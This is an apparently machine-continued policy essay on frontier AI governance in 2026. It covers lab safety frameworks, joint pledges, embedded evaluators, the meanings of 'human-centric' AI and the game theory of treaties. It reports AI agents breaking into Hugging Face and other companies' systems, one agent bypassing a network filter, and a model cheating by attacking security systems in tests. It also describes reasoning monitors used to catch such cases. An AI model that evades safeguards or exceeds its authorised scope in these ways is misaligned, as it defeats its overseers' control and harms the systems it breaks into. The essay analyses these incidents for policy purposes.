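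That met the threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals using Astra to attack someone and against Astra doing something unauthorised by itself. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more criminal requests and added automatic filters as a backup. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious tasks. It also ran tests based on the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

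On 1 September OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and cleared Astra for release. It restricted the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, with more defenders to follow. It also warned ordinary users that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from the first warning to the decision. No regulator is likely to move that fast, and OpenAI has explained its reasoning in more detail than most industries do. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its rule doesn't set a number for "sufficiently", so nobody outside the company can show that it broke the rule. About one forbidden request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and readers have to trust that the filters behind them catch enough of those. The trap tests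 for one kind of cheating in one setting, and another tester using a different scenario could get a different result.

The framework also had a gap that OpenAI found only after the breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the company had not monitored all training and use of models with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. Few outside regulators could have designed such a rule, but an outsider might have asked earlier why some runs weren't monitored.

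### Promises the labs have made together

A policy that binds one company does little about its competitors, so the labs have also made joint promises.

| Measure | Companies | Main promise | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Share safety research and information about threats | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first, including firms from China, South Korea and the Emirates | Publish a safety policy, and don't build or release a model whose severe risks exceed the company's own limits | Publication |
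| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can warn one another about a vulnerability or a worrying ability in a model. These warnings are useful, but the Forum cannot make a member act on them.

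The Seoul commitments had more effect. Companies made them at a summit in May 2024 and promised to publish their safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen companies eventually did, but some signatories did not. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but said that governments also needed to enforce transparency about these policies. California has since required the largest developers to publish them. The promise not to build a model above the risk limit has had less effect, because each company sets its own limit and can change it.

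In late July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, employees of the labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to create tools for controlling how fast AI research becomes automated. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures when The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories didn't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

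Some went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that the world might need to slow development at some point. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, answers that governments and companies have to prepare in advance, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. The people who build these systems addressed their letter to a government, although they could have asked their own managers to slow down.

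Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each lab admits a team of outside evaluators with continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
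2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that companies review one another's models, but LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) points out that he didn't commit xAI to outside evaluators.

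In practice, the access has been slightly narrower than promised. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic gives six employees of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team, except to user data, legal material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories the two defined in advance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of letting the evaluators in but thinks the labs have stopped short of full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. Even so, METR is in a much better position than it was during its summer inquiry at OpenAI.

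OpenAI was slower, and was still finalising contracts with evaluators in October when it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators who depend on staff for information will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

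The leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, extending a weaker version of the idea to much of the American industry. Google and Meta signed it but did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, and to stop them from breaking into other systems, which covers the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face breach.

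Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides neither a common auditor nor a common method of testing, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their word. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*), so it would be hard for them to argue later that such a law was unworkable.

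### What the labs did in 2026

The labs have sometimes slowed down to their own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents.

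OpenAI had to halt work again after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

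The shelved release is stronger evidence for self-governance than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product on the basis of its own tests. Most of the pauses followed a breach, when almost any company would have stopped to repair its systems. The shelved release is also a reason for caution about those tests. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it stayed within its authorised scope, but by the end of the month a newer version did not do so reliably.

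On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that training will now begin in January, and that Anthropic released new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. The releases are consistent with Amodei's longstanding position that he wants a slower pace rather than a halt, but customers and competitors would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

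In February Anthropic had dropped its most important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky's test of how often a company revises its policy is misleading here, because this revision removed a protection. Anthropic has still chosen to slow down since then, but it can reverse that choice, and outsiders could at least hold it to the old pledge.

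In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that the company revealed another case in September. Including OpenAI's two escapes, the two labs with perhaps the most developed safety policies repeatedly lost control of their own tests within a few months. They deserve some credit for disclosing this, and other labs may have had similar incidents and said nothing. But the case for self-governance assumes that a lab knows what its systems are doing, and for a while these labs did not know.

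Even before this, the labs had scored poorly on an independent index, the *AI Safety Index* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. Eight outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

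The institute has a position of its own. The experts could also judge only what companies chose to disclose, so an open company with middling practices may score higher than a secretive one with good practices. For these reasons, the ranking is more useful than the exact grades. It suggests that the labs that talk most about safety do more than the rest, and that the labs differ too much to trust or distrust as a group.

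### Safety as a selling point

The most common objection is that companies can't be trusted to judge a danger from which they profit. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts most of Amodei's warning about a commercial race but observes that Amodei is winning it. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought investors would be paying partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety, which such an essay reinforces.

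A commercial motive doesn't make Amodei wrong, and it may help good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks this happens. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the measure. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The process is plausible for practices that engineers and customers can see, and Altman's quick promise on evaluators looks like an example.

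It works less well for measures that are expensive and hard to see. A lab can advertise a board committee, but few customers will know how many of its training runs had a working monitor. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger when the responsible company leads the field, and that leading the field speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, concludes that the stronger effect does not justify the acceleration.

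Evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, and nobody has settled who should pay them. If the labs do, an evaluator that reports unfavorable results may lose its income. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in it and take no funding from it. This rule is sensible, but it means someone else has to pay, and no one is obliged to without a law.

### Why a lab can't easily slow down alone

Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it can take the other's customers if the other slows and avoid losing its own if the other races. So both race, the result neither wanted. The money at stake adds to the pressure. Axios reports that about 40% of the value of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. American labs also fear that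 slowing down would hand the lead to China.

The labs propose to make promises that others can check. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a coordinated slowdown would need a way for labs to verify that their rivals had slowed, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Embedded evaluators could do some of this verification among American labs. But detecting that a rival is racing wouldn't stop it, so the labs would also need some penalty, and companies have few that they can legally impose on one another.

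Competition law may prevent the labs from agreeing to limits on their models. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a deal to train smaller models or release them later could look like such a restriction. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and by November lawyers were advising on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

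An older proposal shows which kinds of coordination are most exposed. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the others would also pause related work until they had met certain safety conditions. They offered four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- The developers agree in advance to pause together.
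- One auditor tests everyone's models, and all agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

Joint agreements probably carry the most antitrust risk for the companies, whether or not they share an auditor. If each developer decides alone, the legal risk is small, but the dilemma remains and there is little protection. A legal requirement removes most of the legal risk and most of the dilemma. Antitrust law is therefore more a reason to involve a government in coordination than a reason to avoid coordinating. It is also a weak excuse for refusing to share safety research or to adopt evaluators individually, since neither requires an agreement to produce less.

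### Developers who stay outside

Even perfect cooperation among the six companies in the White House Accord would leave out Microsoft, the European labs and every Chinese lab. The Chinese labs matter most because several publish open-weight models close to the frontier. A Chinese company did join the Seoul commitments, so including Chinese labs is possible, but those commitments required much less than a slowdown would. Nicolas Papernot, a researcher quoted in the Inquirer, warns that smaller models also raise security concerns, so a pact among the leading labs would miss some of the danger even if it included the Chinese labs.

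Defenders can reply that the leading labs' models are the ones with untested abilities, so safeguards at those labs give everyone more time. That argument is reasonable for a few months, but it weakens as others catch up, and a leading lab that delays too long loses its lead.

A company can also join a voluntary scheme and do very little. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to satisfy on paper. He adds that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy that it treats as its real one. Compliance on paper is as much a problem for legislators as for voluntary schemes.

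### When the labs ask for laws

The labs' own leaders no longer claim that voluntary measures are enough. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His outline for American legislation has five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) sets out:

- companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
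- independent testers examine it, and the government may block a model it considers unsafe;
- evaluators work inside the labs;
- companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Amodei's other positions count somewhat against the suspicion that a large company wants rules that small competitors can't afford. He would let American states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the new rules. A firm that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. A law is also the obvious way out of the prisoner's dilemma, because it binds the competitor who would otherwise race ahead.

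Others think he asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, responded to the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Separately, Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, although that is a long time away at the current pace of AI development.

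The AI Futures Project would have the government limit risk directly, not just require procedures. *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that a company must cause less than a 1% risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe in any month, as assessed by third parties. The researchers admit that this needs more preparation and would be difficult to do competently. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% in a year. Experts can estimate such a risk, however roughly, but whether anyone may impose it on the rest of the world is a political decision, and skill at building models gives a company no special right to make that decision.

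Amodei's plan would move that decision from the companies to the US government. Barbados and Australia would be safer if Washington blocked a dangerous model, but their governments would still have no say if Washington allowed one to be released.

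## What "human-centric" AI means to the different parties

Governments that disagree about who should regulate AI often describe their goal in the same words. Brussels, Tokyo and Beijing all say they want AI to be "human-centric", "human-centred" or "people-centred". They use these words for at least four different aims:

- protecting the rights of individuals;
- keeping humans in control of AI systems;
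- improving people's welfare and helping countries develop;
- preserving humanity's place, so that AI does not replace people in work, relationships and decisions.

Most official texts combine several of these aims without ranking them. When the aims conflict, each government can follow the one it prefers and still claim to be keeping its word.

The phrase was in use before governments adopted it. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu released a product called Human Centric AI Zinrai in 2015. Several official texts adopted the wording in spring 2019. *Comparison of AI guidelines*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates Japan's national principles to 29 March, an EU expert group's ethics guidelines to 8 April, and the recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to 22 May. On 9 June the G20 (2019) declared its support for the OECD's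 principles. As G20 members, the United States and China had both accepted the language within eleven weeks of the Japanese text.

### Rights and control

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a good example of the rights meaning. It groups "human-centred values" with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and lists non-discrimination, privacy, individual autonomy and labour rights among them. Under the Recommendation, developers and operators should also give people harmed by an AI system the information they need to challenge its output. The OECD's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, a database entry, still uses an older heading for this principle, "Human-centred values and fairness". The current heading is more specific because it names human rights and the rule of law.

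The EU uses the phrase in law. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the AI Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The same sentence mentions the internal market first and support for innovation last, so the EU wants Europeans both to use more AI and to be safe from it. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts these binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere.

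In the OECD text, human oversight is one of the safeguards for rights. In 2024 the member governments also asked for ways to safely override, repair or retire systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. By 2026 many governments treated control as an aim in itself. The Finnish-Norwegian call, published on the Finnish president's website, demands that AI remain under "human direction, oversight and control". The signatories don't define these words, but a natural reading is that people should set a system's goals, watch what it does and be able to stop it.

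China uses very similar language. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (2026), Sun quotes Xi Jinping repeating the point in Shanghai in July. Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

Rival governments can probably agree most easily on human control as the meaning of "human-centric", because it protects people from AI systems without limiting how a government treats its citizens. A ministry that fully controls a surveillance system can still use it to violate citizens' rights. The Finnish-Norwegian call partly covers this by requiring states to develop and use AI in line with international law, which includes human rights law. But its three requests concern the safety of frontier models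 and who can evaluate them, and none gives individuals a way to complain.

### Welfare and humanity's place

Japan's principles come from the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, a government advisory group of academics, executives and other experts. The council had a practical reason to stress welfare, because it hoped AI would help with Japan's ageing population, shortage of workers and emptying villages. Its human-centric principle combines three of the four meanings. AI must not infringe fundamental rights, it should expand people's abilities and help them pursue their own well-being, and people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". The council also warned against depending too much on AI, years before chatbots made that a common worry.

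China's 2023 initiative puts welfare first, calling for a "people-centered approach" with the goal of "increasing the wellbeing of humanity". It claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Much of it covers states' duties to each other: suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems". It also addresses individuals, opposing discrimination and the illegal collection of personal data. But if each government decides what serves its people, a foreigner who objects to its choices can be accused of interfering.

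The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* combines rights, control and welfare. It describes itself as "development-oriented" and anchored in human rights law, and promises a "human-centric approach" with "effective human oversight". A government that cares mainly about development and one that cares mainly about rights can each find its priority in it, which probably helps explain why all 193 states adopted it.

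*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) centres on the fear that AI will replace people. More than 900 people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. According to the Future of Life Institute, a coalition drafted its 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The signatories reject a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. They would deny AI systems legal personhood and not let AI replace family, friendship or faith communities.

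This aim differs from control, because a company could fully control a chatbot that takes the place of a child's friends. It also differs from welfare, since people might be richer and healthier if machines took over everything they used to do. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supports the declaration's spirit but adds in its own statement that work is "an essential element of human dignity". Its members could therefore object to losing their jobs even if the government fully replaced their wages.

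The declaration's website also has a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The question paired a reassuring option with an alarming one, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept the 33 principles or any drawbacks they might have.

### Where translation blurs the difference

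The term "people-centred" is not a reliable sign of Chinese influence, though an English reader might take it as one because it sounds more collective than "human-centric". *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), published in China Daily in May, uses "human-centered" for new Chinese guidelines on AI ethics and safety. The same newspaper published *People-centered AI vision garners broad support* (Cao, 2026) in July. In December 2025, UN member states committed themselves to a "people-centred digital future" grounded in human rights, according to *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (Global Issues, 2025).

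The Chinese phrase behind the 2023 initiative is *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "taking people as the foundation". *Ren* can mean one person or people in general, so the phrase leaves open whether the individual or the community comes first. Chinese has a separate word, *renmin*, for "the people" as a political body, but English translators often use "people-centred" for both. The official English version of the initiative refers to respecting the rights and interests of "humanity", whereas Asia News Network's *AI for good* has "the people". A country's people, unlike humanity, have a government that claims to act for them, but neither version of the sentence gives rights to a particular person who could bring a complaint.

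The ministry's English version of the same sentence makes "ensuring social security" a premise of AI development. The Chinese term means the safety of society, which a government could cite as a reason to limit someone's rights, but the English looks like a promise of pensions and benefits.

### A welfare payment, judged four ways

Suppose a government uses an AI system to decide who receives a welfare payment. In tests, it makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, but nobody can explain why it refuses a particular person. An official approves every decision before it takes effect. Whether this use of AI is human-centric depends on what the term means.

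| Meaning | May the government use the system? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | No, unless a person can effectively contest a refusal | What refused applicants are told, how many appeals succeed, and error rates for different groups |
| Human control | Yes if approval is enough, no if the official must understand the decision | How many wrong recommendations officials catch, and how much time they have for each case |
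| Welfare and development | Yes, and it may even have a duty to | Wrong refusals, overpayments and delays, compared with the old procedure |
| Humanity's place | No if the official only confirms what the machine decided, or if the ministry imposed the system by decree | What officials still decide themselves, and whether elected representatives approved the change |

Under the OECD text, the ministry needs to explain the factors behind a decision only "where feasible and useful", so it could argue that explaining them isn't feasible. But the next clause, on information for challenging an output, doesn't repeat that exception. The ministry could perhaps satisfy it by showing the applicant the data it held on her, letting her correct any errors and having someone decide her case again without the system. It would also have to check for discrimination, because a system that is accurate overall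 may still often be wrong about, say, recent immigrants.

The official's approval is the weakest part of the arrangement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* defines meaningful control as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" a system. This official has the authority to override the system but can't understand it. If she agrees with it 99% of the time, the system may be excellent, or she may have stopped checking. The ministry could test whether she is still checking by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many she catches.

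Replacing the system with one that people can understand would not satisfy everyone. Imagine that the unexplained system gets 2% of 100,000 cases wrong and a simpler formula gets 5% wrong. The formula would make 3,000 more mistakes, and some of the people affected would be unable to buy food or pay rent. Someone who cares most about welfare has a strong reason to prefer the unexplained system. Someone who cares most about rights can reply that people can spot the formula's mistakes and appeal against them. If none of the unexplained system's mistakes were corrected, appeals would have to fix 60% of the formula's mistakes to bring it level. Appeals may fix fewer than that, because many poor applicants have no time or help to make one. Evidence could settle how many people each method fails, but the two sides could still disagree about how much a person's right to an explanation is worth.

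### What US and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the two powers, and its focus on specific risks and rules makes it a useful check on the slogans. It draws on 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, standards, party documents and company papers. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they dealt with. Two of the researchers independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

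| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, lack of robustness | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

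China and the United States agree more about AI's risks than about what anyone should be required to do. Both want users to know more about AI systems, for example, but their disclosure rules overlap little. Both also want evaluations, but the word can refer to different practices. Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. One Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, while American documents focused on whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

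Overlap was weak on privacy and liability, two of the topics a person with a grievance would rely on most. This fits the suspicion that Washington and Beijing are further apart on individual rights than on reliable, controllable systems. But the weak overlap on privacy may partly be due to the choice of documents, because Siddiqui and colleagues left out related laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. The ratings also depend on the researchers' judgement, and they did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages.

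The American half of the comparison is out of date because it relies heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. The comparison also excluded international declarations, where governments most often use phrases like "people-centred", and had no category for "human-centric". The results therefore show which duties the two countries might discuss, but not what either means by "human-centric".

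Siddiqui and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons, which are similarly mixed. Some found that the United States and China both hope to spread AI's benefits fairly, and that their rules on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity partly overlap. Others stressed the contrast between a market-driven American approach and a more centralised Chinese one.

### Whether the phrase is empty

A principle that every government accepts may require nothing of any of them. The G20 text is some evidence of this, since G20 members "support" the OECD's general principles but only "take note of" the recommendations on what governments should do. The welfare example is stronger evidence, because a ministry and its critics could both call their positions human-centric.

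The phrase still has content, because most of its four meanings can be violated. OpenAI's agents were not under human control when they broke into Hugging Face. A ministry that refuses someone a payment and gives her no way to object has violated her rights, at least as the OECD describes them. The ban on legal personhood for AI is also definite, although other parts of the pro-human declaration, such as the hope that AI will strengthen families, are vague. The welfare meaning comes closest to being empty, because almost any company can say that its products will benefit people eventually. Testing that claim requires specifying which people, by when, and compared with what.

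A shared phrase can also help to start a negotiation. Diplomats who accept it can move on from whether AI should serve people to what each government does to ensure it. In the Compact, all UN members promised "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms" against human rights harms from digital technology, so a delegate can fairly ask another government where its citizens go to complain. Agreement on general words has sometimes led to more specific ones, as when OECD members added the passage on overriding systems in 2024. But a government may also point to its signature as proof that it has done enough.

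Three days after the Finnish-Norwegian call, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such appeals in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but wanted governments to move directly to enforcement. He asked every country to require a license before a company develops or releases a system, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. These duties would give some force to the control meaning of "human-centric". They would do little for the applicant in the welfare example, because a safe and licensed system could still reject her application without giving a reason.

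Each meaning needs its own duty, owed by someone in particular:

- **Rights:** an agency that uses AI to decide about a person tells her so, shows her the data it used and lets her appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.
- **Control:** the operator names the people who can stop the system, tests whether they notice its errors and reports failures to a regulator.
- **Welfare:** the government publishes measured results against the previous procedure and withdraws a system that does worse. Rich countries that promise poorer ones access to AI state how much they will pay and when.
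- **Humanity's place:** a legislature votes before AI takes over a public function, and the organisation that uses the AI stays liable for what it does.

An authority must also be able to enforce these duties. A national court is the natural choice for the rights duty, and many governments would resist an international body that told them to pay one of their own citizens. Governments have less reason to treat control of frontier systems as a domestic matter, since escaped AI agents can cross borders. An international agreement is therefore more likely to begin with control, and people with complaints against their own government would still depend on its laws.

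## Which countries must take part, and what would bring them in

An agreement to keep frontier AI under control has to include the countries whose companies build it. It is less clear whether it also needs the other 190 or so. Demanding rules put some governments off, and weakening them until every government accepts may leave rules that change very little. How many countries are needed also depends on the danger, since one careless country can undo some safeguards but hardly affect others.

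### Why wide agreements tend to be weak

No authority can make a state sign a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would react, and the membership is stable only if no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

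Suppose ten identical countries are developing AI. A country that slows down loses 3.5 units but makes each of the ten, itself included, 1 unit safer. No country slows down alone, because it would lose 3.5 units to gain 1. If all ten joined a treaty to slow down, each would have a net gain of 6.5. But a country that left would still gain 9 from the others' restraint and lose nothing, so members would keep leaving until four remained. Each of those four loses 3.5 and gains 4. If one left, the other three would each be losing 3.5 to gain 3, so they would give up too, and the country that left would lose its net gain of half a unit. The treaty therefore settles at four members, each with a net gain of half a unit, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

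If the cost of slowing down rises to 8.5, the treaty is worth keeping only with at least nine members, and by the same reasoning nine stay. But even if all ten cooperated, each would gain only 1.5. In this model, the more cooperation would achieve, the fewer members a treaty attracts. Barrett later argued that governments may do better with a treaty that requires less of each member, because members then save less by leaving and more of them stay.

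Real countries differ in size, and the United States and China are large enough to get much of the benefit of their own caution, which makes them easier to keep in an AI treaty. But a country that stays out could overtake the members as well as save money.

A treaty can also give states more reason to join. It can deny chips to outsiders, as Belfield proposes, or pay states to join. It can also take effect only once enough states have ratified it, so that no state is bound alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. A similar clause based on shares of compute would work badly for AI, because by Epoch AI's estimates the United States would meet a two-thirds threshold by itself, and all countries except China would together reach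 90%. The clause would have to require ratification by the United States and China by name.

### One careless country or two careful ones

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett contrasts deflecting an asteroid with eradicating smallpox. One capable country could deflect the asteroid for everybody, but every country had to stop its own smallpox outbreaks, since any one could have reinfected the rest. AI poses both kinds of problem. Only a frontier lab can lose control of the most capable model, so careful testing there protects everyone, whatever countries without such labs do. But when many developers can build a dangerous ability, who gets it depends on the least careful of them.

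| Rule | Who has to take part | What one absent country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test and monitor the most capable models | The United States and China | Little, until its own labs catch up |
| Don't publish the weights of dangerous models | Every country with a developer able to build one | Release a model that anyone can copy |
| Control advanced chips | The countries that make them or through which they pass | Resell them to others |
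| Share reports of incidents | As many countries as possible | Leave a gap, though the other reports stay useful |
| Ban superintelligence | Eventually every country able to build it | Defeat the purpose |

An ability can move from the first row to the second. One that only two labs' models have in January may be in a freely downloadable model by summer. An agreement with few members is therefore enough only until everyone else catches up.

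### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI measures overall ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older one in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading labs don't always release their best models.

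The British AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this second result because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

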